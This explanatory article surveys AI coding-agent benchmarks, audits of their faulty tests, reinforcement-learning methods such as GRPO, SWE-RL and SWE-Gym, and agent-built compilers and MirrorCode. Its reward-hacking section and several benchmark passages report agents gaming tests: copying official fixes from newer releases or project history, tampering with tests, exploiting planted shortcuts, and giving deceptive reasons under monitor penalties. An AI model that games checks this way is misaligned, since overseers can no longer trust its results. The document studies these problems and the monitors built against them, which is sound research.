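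OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9 per cent and had risen by only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, it had engineers examine the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks.

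The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details not given in the issue. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The original fix happened to include a new function named "get_annotation", and the tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start.

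In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the issue didn't ask for. A SymPy task describes one missing root of an equation, but the original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests check all of them.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some official fixes. Given only the task's ID, Gemini wrote out the fix to Django's username checks, including the line numbers.

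In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' performance on issues resolved before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. By 2026 the tasks had been public for over two years, and people had discussed them widely.

A model that has memorized a fix might have solved the task without it. The clearest evidence that memory helped comes from the tasks with unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the issue did not specify, and the model's chain of thought included the fact that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

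The later scores raise the same suspicion. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in September, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing the names a project's programmers would have chosen, or the audit may have wrongly labeled some tasks impossible. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "flawed".

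### SWE-bench Pro lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had built it from longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each task, and their verdicts put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

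Some of the broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible. If all of them were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent. The engineers most often complained about tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete patch could pass. Such tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so the score of 80.3 per cent is hard to interpret.

Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models cheated by copying the fix from the project's recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that DeepSWE takes its problems from private codebases, which models are less likely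 to have seen in training.

Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE too. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* now combines versions of Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode with a test of technical questions about code. An agent that passes a task by breaking the rules, for example by looking up the solution, scores zero for that attempt.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers more than bug fixes. The agent works in a terminal and must produce a result, such as a working server, a trained model or a repaired database. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. The best agents scored under 65 per cent when it appeared.

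They soon caught up. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists a top score of 87.64 per cent in October 2026, and Vals AI has retired that version too. The benchmark's developers had already replaced it in July with version 3.0, whose 74 tasks are much harder. At the launch, Terminal-Bench reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8 per cent on version 2.1 and 33.8 per cent on 3.0.

The developers also tried to prevent the problems that had ruined SWE-bench. Before accepting a task, they run an agent that tries to cheat on it. The tests run on a separate system that agents can't reach. The developers now repair the benchmark regularly, as they would other software. Version 4.0, released in August, dropped eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. Terminal-Bench lists 19 others that needed fixing. Agents now have eight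 hours for each task.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives results for several Anthropic models, all of them running in Claude Code:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score on version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 23.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 64.8% |

At that rate, version 4.0 will not last long either. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists top scores of 67.2 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from China, 65.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With only 66 tasks, a three-point difference is about two tasks, so the order of the three means little.

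### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, which Cognition launched in June 2026, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would make them reject a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the maintainers' other criteria it meets, including some about style and readability.

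Several of the checks address weaknesses of SWE-bench. If a patch uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to that name before they run, so the Pylint patch would have had a fair test. The agent must also write its own tests, which have to fail on the old code, because a test that passes there can't detect the problem.

At the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8 per cent on the 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude did this for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject it, because if anyone later changed where warnings go, each long warning would be split between two places.

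Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version of the benchmark gave a score of zero to agents that looked up solutions online, and that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check them for faulty tests as OpenAI did with SWE-bench.

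## Training models on whether their code works: SWE-RL and SWE-Gym

SWE-agent let a model run code and see the results, but it did not use those results to update the model's weights. In late 2024, researchers began using such results to train models on real bug fixes. A test that rejected correct code could then train a model to avoid correct solutions, as well as score it inaccurately.

### What imitation leaves out

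A model trained on public code learns to imitate finished work. A merged patch contains the programmer's final changes, but not the searches, failed attempts and test runs that came first. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 19,008 training tasks that came with SWE-bench each had a human patch, but no record of the programmer's steps and no working setup for running the code.

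Fine-tuning on complete runs by a stronger agent fills part of the gap, since those runs include the commands and their output. But the stronger agent makes different mistakes from the weaker model that imitates it, so the weaker model sees few examples of how to recover from its own. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy code, and an agent's prompt includes its earlier mistakes, so one error can easily lead to more.

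Imitation also gives a model no practice at avoiding wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared several training methods on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers worked better when the answers came from the current version of the model as it trained, rather than all from the starting version. The difference appeared late in training, when the two versions had become less alike. A method that also made wrong answers less likely worked better still.

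### The group-relative advantage

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It works like this for code:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group.
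4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for those with a negative one.

The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that one of four attempts passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

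√((0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.433

The passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The standard deviation of 0.433 follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of attempts. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this convention varies. Dividing by three instead of four would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

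| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | |

Training compares each attempt's reward with the mean for all attempts at the same task, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

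GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent breaks a file, notices the error, repairs it and passes the tests, training reinforces both the mistake and the repair. But over many attempts, runs that include the mistake without the repair will mostly fail, so the model gets practice at recovery that imitation could not provide.

In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, this training made the model's most common answer correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. The model apparently became more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. The experiments tested one small model on math problems, so the result may not hold for the much larger training runs that followed.

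### SWE-RL rewards similarity to the human patch

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to bug fixing without running any code during training. They collected about 11 million pull requests from GitHub, excluding the projects in SWE-bench, and selected good examples of bug fixes. The model received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, plus some files that did not need changing. It then reasoned about the problem and wrote a patch.

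A patch in the wrong format received a reward of −1. Any other patch received a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the human patch. In each of 1,600 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or about 819,000 answers in all. Testing that many patches would have taken a lot of compute, and most of the projects had no ready-made setup for running tests.

To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they gave every version the files that needed changing and one attempt.

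| Version | Patches in a usable format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the SWE-RL model's improvement over the original model came from learning the format. The fairer comparison is with the imitation model, which learned from the same pull requests. The SWE-RL model solved 26 more of the 500 tasks than the imitation model, a gain of 5.2 percentage points. It also did better than the original on tests of mathematics and short functions. The imitation model did worse than the original on short functions, solving 73.2 per cent of an extended version of HumanEval, compared with 76.2 per cent for the original and 79.9 per cent for the SWE-RL model.

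SWE-RL's model scored 41.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified when it found the relevant files itself and wrote 500 patches for each task. It also wrote tests, which the system ran to choose one patch to submit. SWE-RL therefore needed to run code to get its best results, although it had avoided doing so in training. With 20 patches per task, the score was 33.6 per cent.

Like BLEU, text similarity can score faulty code above correct code. Wei and colleagues used Python's standard comparison tool, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both texts. If the human code is "return x if x >= y else y", the faulty "return x if x <= y else y" scores 0.96, while the correct "return max(x, y)" scores about 0.54. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their reward might discourage the model from finding other correct solutions.

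Rewarding similarity at least gives partial credit to patches that are close to the reference patch. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still near zero at the end of training, and the model repaired fewer bugs than the one trained on similarity.

### SWE-Gym makes the tests run

SWE-Gym, which Pan and colleagues released two months before SWE-RL, required more preparation. They extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 Python projects, then concentrated on 11 projects and built a working environment for each task, with the right version of every library. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. They kept the 2,438 tasks on which the human fix made more tests pass. In these environments, an agent could work on a real project, run its code and have its final patch tested.

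Pan and colleagues trained their model by imitation rather than with GRPO. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on 491 runs that passed the tests. The version with 32 billion parameters went from solving 7.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified to 20.6 per cent. The share of runs in which it got stuck repeating the same action fell from 29.4 to 23.8 per cent.

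They also trained a second model to estimate, from the record of a run, whether it had succeeded. Using it to pick the best of 16 runs raised the score to 32.0 per cent. Perfect selection would have scored 42.8 per cent.

Pan and colleagues found that adding the agent's own successful runs to its training data made it worse. They collected 868 successful runs from the fine-tuned model and trained the original model on these and the 491 earlier ones. It scored 8.7 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3 per cent when trained on the 491 alone. They suggested that a stronger starting model or a better training method might be needed. Unlike GRPO, their method did not learn from failed runs.

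SWE-RL and SWE-Gym had opposite strengths as sources of reward:

| | SWE-RL | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the reward | Similarity to the human patch | Whether the patch passes the tests |
| Supply of tasks | Selected from 11 million pull requests | 2,438 tasks |
| A correct patch unlike the human one | Low reward | Full reward, if the tests are fair |
| A nearly correct patch | High reward | No reward |
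| What the model practises | Writing one patch | Searching, editing and running code |

Tests became the usual way to score agents' code during training, although *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) still describes running them as a bottleneck. Their advantage over scoring code by its similarity to a reference solution depends on whether they are fair.

### The audit of SWE-Gym

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym's tests in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed each check in the tests that a fix had to pass. If either model suspected a check might reject correct code, AI agents wrote a different fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The check counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the reviewing models considered reasonable.

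Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 per cent had a test that rejected correct fixes. One issue in the data-analysis library pandas called for phasing out a feature but didn't give the wording of the warning, and the hidden test required the official sentence word for word. In another task, adding one sentence to the issue raised a model's success from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

AI models still judged what is reasonable. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 of the suspect checks, and in 33 cases both agreed that the issue and the code did not specify the required detail. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55 per cent.

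In a sample of the original tasks, 74 per cent of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard, and this also removes many of the faulty ones. Discarding them saves computing time but has little effect on what the model learns, because under the advantage formula every advantage is zero when every attempt fails, so these tasks would have taught it almost nothing.

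The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves. In one group of eight attempts at the pandas task, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the official sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because of their wording. The standard formula would give the two that passed an advantage of +1.73 and the six that failed −0.58. In training on the original tasks, about a fifth of the groups the model could learn from came from faulty tasks that it sometimes solved.

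Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the 9-billion-parameter model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved in a 397-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and in a revised version of SWE-bench Pro.

| Training tasks | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
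| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks improved results by 2.4 and 2.7 points more on the two benchmarks than training on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. These are small differences for three runs, and on each benchmark the best run on original tasks beat the worst run on audited ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, however, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team similarly found in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that removing tasks with unclear issues or mismatched tests improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

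Tests also commonly accepted wrong code. At least 26 per cent of the passing patches that Zhang and colleagues examined broke something that had worked before. They added tests that caught about a quarter of similar patches during training, but benchmark scores did not clearly change. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches and could miss an improvement, so this result doesn't prove that such errors are harmless.

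### Reward hacking

Training on tests also rewards an agent for passing them without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives examples from bug-fixing tasks. Instead of finding and repairing a fault in an old version of a library, the agent downloaded a newer release and copied the official fix from it. The patch passed the tests and earned the full reward.

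*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found fixes in a project's recorded history and copied code from leftover build files. A human programmer might reasonably do the same at work, but a model rewarded for this in training learns to look up answers, which is useless for a bug nobody has fixed yet.

The Qwen team measured which shortcuts helped agents pass the tests. In its training data, 60 per cent of all runs passed. The agent retrieved an existing solution in 4 per cent of runs, and 72 per cent of those passed. Runs in which the agent tampered with the tests passed less often than average, probably because the team had already secured the environments against tampering.

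Telling agents not to cheat helps only a little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents exploited them. Prompts that stressed valid methods reduced this by 6.2 percentage points. Cheating rates vary a lot with the setting. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered tests so that no honest solution could pass. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites *ImpossibleBench* cheating rates of about 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 when the agents had a full scaffold.

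Xiaomi's main defence was to remove opportunities to cheat. It deleted later project history and leftover files, blocked access to outside copies of the code, and used a separate agent to look for remaining loopholes. The agent found many that the developers had not seen in training. The developers closed these and reran the agent until it found no more. Xiaomi also checked runs during training and set the reward to zero for confirmed cheating. Because each attempt's advantage is calculated relative to the others in its group, a zero reward still makes cheating less likely whenever other attempts in the group succeed.

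The Qwen team relied more on a monitor that penalised suspicious actions in each run, such as opening the original pull request. The team regularly reviewed new runs and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. The next table compares models trained with and without the monitor, with results averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious actions | 40.2% | 60.5% |
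| Passed with suspicious actions | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall but solved far more legitimately. Without the monitor, legitimate success fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate could stay high, so a team watching only the pass rate might have missed the problem. The monitor also flagged the suspicious runs in this comparison, so any trick it did not detect would count as a legitimate success.

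*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues against penalties. In its experiments, penalties either taught models to give deceptive reasons for their actions or punished valid solutions that the monitor had misjudged. The paper instead proposes repairing the faulty environment during training, without penalizing the model. This avoided both problems in tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that edited code in a single turn. Repair may be harder with agents that work over many steps, as the Qwen team's did.

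Another proposal, inoculation prompting, instead changes the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that merely passes the tests. The model then learns to do this when asked and not as a general habit, and prompts in normal use leave out the request. Anthropic cites work in which this reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but warns that good prompts can be hard to choose in advance and that the effect sometimes weakened with longer training.

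### Training compared with better scaffolds

In 2024, the choice of scaffold could matter more than training. Wei and colleagues list scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified ranging from 33.6 per cent with SWE-agent to 53.0 per cent with OpenHands, another open-source agent. Pan and colleagues' model solved 3.0 per cent of SWE-bench Lite in OpenHands before fine-tuning and 15.3 per cent afterwards. Without fine-tuning, it solved 19.0 per cent in a scaffold with a fixed sequence of steps.

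Evidence that training helps has grown since then. In OpenAI's 2025 results on programming contests, a better-trained model outscored an earlier one that used an elaborate selection procedure. *MiMo-V2.6* gives more direct evidence for coding agents. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on the DeepSWE benchmark from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7. After training, the smaller model scored well above the larger model's starting score, even though the larger model has more than three times as many parameters. Training cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, and a typical attempt was more than 100,000 tokens long.

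This, together with the strong results of recent models in scaffolds that offer little more than a shell, makes training the more likely reason why agents in 2026 can keep working productively through long tasks. The evidence is still incomplete. Xiaomi was testing its own models, and a benchmark score does not show whether a model makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also warns that the way researchers run and check agents can account for much of an apparent gain.

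Xiaomi also used scaffolds in training, choosing many small ones with different tools and prompts because a model trained in only one may learn habits that fail in others. A scaffold can still help a model after reinforcement learning. Lee and Huang also tried SolidCoder on two such models, and on contest problems it beat CodeSIM by 4.2 percentage points with one and 3.0 with the other.

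## Programs built without human help: compiler experiments and MirrorCode

On SWE-bench, an agent changes a few dozen lines in a project that people designed. In 2026, several groups tested how large a program agents could write from an empty folder, without any human-written code. Most chose compilers or copies of existing programs, because a computer can check the results in detail.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

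On 5 February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account of one such test by its researcher Nicholas Carlini. In the test, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux operating system. They wrote it in Rust, another programming language, without internet access or any code beyond Rust's standard library. Carlini set the goals and a few features of the design.

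A short script ran each agent in an endless loop. When one session ended, the script started another with the same prompt, in a fresh environment and with no memory of the last. The agents therefore kept notes on the state of the project in shared files. No agent was in charge, and they divided the work like this:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement".
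2. If two agents claim the same task, git, the system that stores the shared code, accepts only the first claim. The second agent has to choose something else.
3. The agent does the work in its own copy of the code, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes the file.

Running agents in parallel works only if there are many separate tasks. At first, each agent took a different failing test. Once 99 per cent of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could not be divided this way, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

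Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to get the agents working in parallel again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could move some of them back to GCC and try again. When one of 64 files is responsible, for example, halving the group each time finds it in six rounds. Each agent tested a different selection, so they found different bugs.

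Carlini worked hardest on the tests and other feedback, and warned that with a faulty checker Claude would "solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a system to block such changes. The tests printed very little, to keep useless text out of the prompt. A fast option ran only 1 or 10 per cent of them, because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. The agents wrote all of the compiler, but a person kept improving the checker as they worked.

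### What the compiler could and could not do

The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000 in model charges. It could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites, but it could not compile any large real project.

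The new compiler had several gaps:

- Programs compiled with it ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.
- On x86 processors, Linux starts with a piece of 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it called GCC for this step.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file that can run, still had bugs. The demonstration used GCC's.

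Carlini tried hard to close several of these gaps but didn't fully succeed, because fixes and new features often broke something else. The compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang. Lattner called the code a "competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong team of undergraduates might write.

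### Genesis builds a larger compiler for $44

Six months later, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University reported in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* that they had built a C compiler more than twice as long, at a tiny fraction of the cost. They used a system called Genesis, in which temporary agents work on a lasting project.

Like Carlini's agents, those in Genesis start each session afresh and rely on shared files, but Genesis adds a hierarchy. Each agent starts from the latest accepted version of the project and is responsible for one folder, though it can read the rest. Manager agents split up a task and start new agents for the subfolders, and those agents can do the same. At the bottom, executor agents write and test code in separate copies of the project. The manager above them reviews each change and accepts it, rejects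 it or sends it back.

Later agents start from a version of the project that includes the accepted changes, the tests, and a file in each folder describing what the rest of the project can expect from that folder. The system discards an agent's conversation when the agent's task ends.

| | Carlini | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Organisation | 16 equal agents | Managers and executors, up to five levels deep |
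| Agent sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 |
| Time | Two weeks | 123.4 hours |
| Model charges | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Size | 100,000 lines | 248,989 lines |
| Most demanding program compiled | Linux kernel | SQLite |

The difference in cost, a factor of about 450, is weak evidence about which way of organising agents is better, because DeepSeek V4 Flash is a much cheaper model and compiling the Linux kernel is far harder than compiling SQLite. The number of lines is also weak evidence, since it includes comments and blank lines, and a longer compiler is not necessarily more capable. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once and have not yet compared their hierarchy with a flat team. People also supplied the specification and outside test suites, set milestones and started the second of the two phases.

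Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that the work accumulated. They tested the compiler on 100 random C programs from the generator Csmith. At first, 61 passed, 29 did not compile, six gave wrong results and four ran out of time. After repairs, 93 passed and the other seven ran out of time, as they did with Clang. A later version of the compiler still passed the same 93. Genesis did not always preserve earlier work so well. While it was building a program that draws 3D graphics for web pages, one round of changes fixed 39 test pages but broke five others.

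A project can also change models partway through. Huang and colleagues took another compiler, built by the Chinese model GLM 5.2, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue from the stored files alone. The final version passed all 1,820 of its tests from the LLVM compiler project. However, the set originally had 1,870 tests, and the perfect score means less because some of the excluded tests were for features the compiler did not support.

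Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has used far more agents. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system in which thousands of agents worked on a web browser for a week. The agents made the vast majority of the changes, but Lin expected imperfections and did not intend the browser for outside use.

### An operating system and the tools to build it

Carlini's demonstration still needed GCC's assembler and linker. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026), a much smaller project, did not. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a simple operating system in 35 minutes, then spent 6.2 hours on an assembler, a C compiler and a linker to build it. The kernel has about 5,000 lines and the tools about 6,400. Monperrus set the goals and wrote no code.

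GCC compiled the tools once. The resulting compiler then compiled its own source code, and the new version compiled it again. The second and third versions were byte-for-byte identical, which showed that the result no longer depended on GCC. The compiler could still contain errors, because a compiler can reproduce its own mistakes.

In one such mistake, the compiler read `\b`, the code for a backspace, as the letter b. Every b that a user typed in the finished system therefore acted as a backspace, and "build" came out as "uild". The agent found the mistake with a test that started the whole machine and compared the text on the screen with the expected text.

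Monperrus published the complete record of the session and had ten AI agents list every defect in it. They found 113 in the system, 45 of which produced no error message. Some were hard to detect because two errors cancelled out. For example, the compiler used the same wrong formula to write to arrays and to read from them, so programs seemed to work until a program had to read an array that Linux had written. The agents also found 12 defects in the test tools, the worst of which reported success after a failure.

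### MirrorCode and the gotree run

Single projects do not show how often agents succeed. On 26 June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode, a benchmark that measures this. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In each task, an agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

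The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and cannot use outside libraries. The agent's version must produce exactly the same text output as the original. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent can run the visible ones any number of times. On average, 34 per cent are hidden, so an agent cannot pass by storing a table of known answers. Epoch AI scores the result in a separate environment without the original program, so that an agent cannot pass by submitting code that calls it. A program counts as solved only if the agent's version passes every test.

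The original program has the same role here as the slow reference version in Sketch, but MirrorCode can only test a sample of inputs.

The best-known run involved gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* web page, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's strict rule, though Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect.

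Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent roughly 6 to 49 times as fast.

### Results on all 25 programs

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the solve rates from the launch: 56 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 44 for GPT-5.5 and 32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unsuccessful versions typically still passed at least 90 per cent of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar. The companies behind all three models have since released stronger ones.

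For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run produced a complete solution, and for four more the best run passed over 99 per cent of the tests. In the newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) lists the Python code checker ruff, a mathematics package and an email authentication library among the hardest. Opus 4.7 did rebuild pkl, a 61,000-line configuration language from Apple. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since Clark gives 87,000 lines for qsv_select, which just selects and reorders table columns.

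No model solved any program in the largest of the benchmark's three size groups. One run in that group lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs. Models must rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada has much less public code to learn from. Models get three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. In June, most programs had a limit of 1 billion tokens and no time limit. Leaderboard scores are therefore not comparable with the 56 per cent from the launch.

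### Why the same model solved none of 200 programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a very similar benchmark released seven weeks before MirrorCode, had produced seemingly opposite results. It tested nine models on 200 programs, and no model fully solved any of them. The best model, Opus 4.7, which later led the MirrorCode results, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the programs.

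ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, such as FFmpeg, SQLite and the PHP interpreter, but most are much smaller. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), the benchmark labels 28 programs as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard. The median original program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree. The models did not fully solve even the programs labelled easy.

The conditions were different in other ways:

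| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About two thirds, on average | None |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Programming language | Fixed by the task | The agent's choice |
| Opus 4.7's solve rate | 56% | 0% |

The lack of visible tests probably explains much of the gap. On MirrorCode, a failing visible test shows the agent that it still has work to do. A ProgramBench agent can run the original program, but it has to choose inputs, compare the outputs and decide for itself when it has finished. Runs with Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and runs with GPT-5.4 averaged 16, so most runs ended long before the 1,000-step limit, and a higher limit alone would not have helped much. Neither benchmark tested this explanation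 directly, for example by giving the same agent the same program with and without visible tests.

Visible tests are especially valuable when a program must pass every test. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program. By Dijkstra's formula, a program with a 99 per cent chance of passing each test has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of passing them all. If the chance for each test rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of passing them all is 46 per cent. An agent that can see most of the tests can find and fix many of the remaining faults.

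Yang and colleagues checked whether the tests were unfair and found none that used an option missing from the program's documentation. An agent could in principle discover any expected output by running the original program, but it still had to come up with the right input.

Within a week after the paper recorded a score of zero, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at two reasoning-effort settings. It wrote one version in C and the other in Python.

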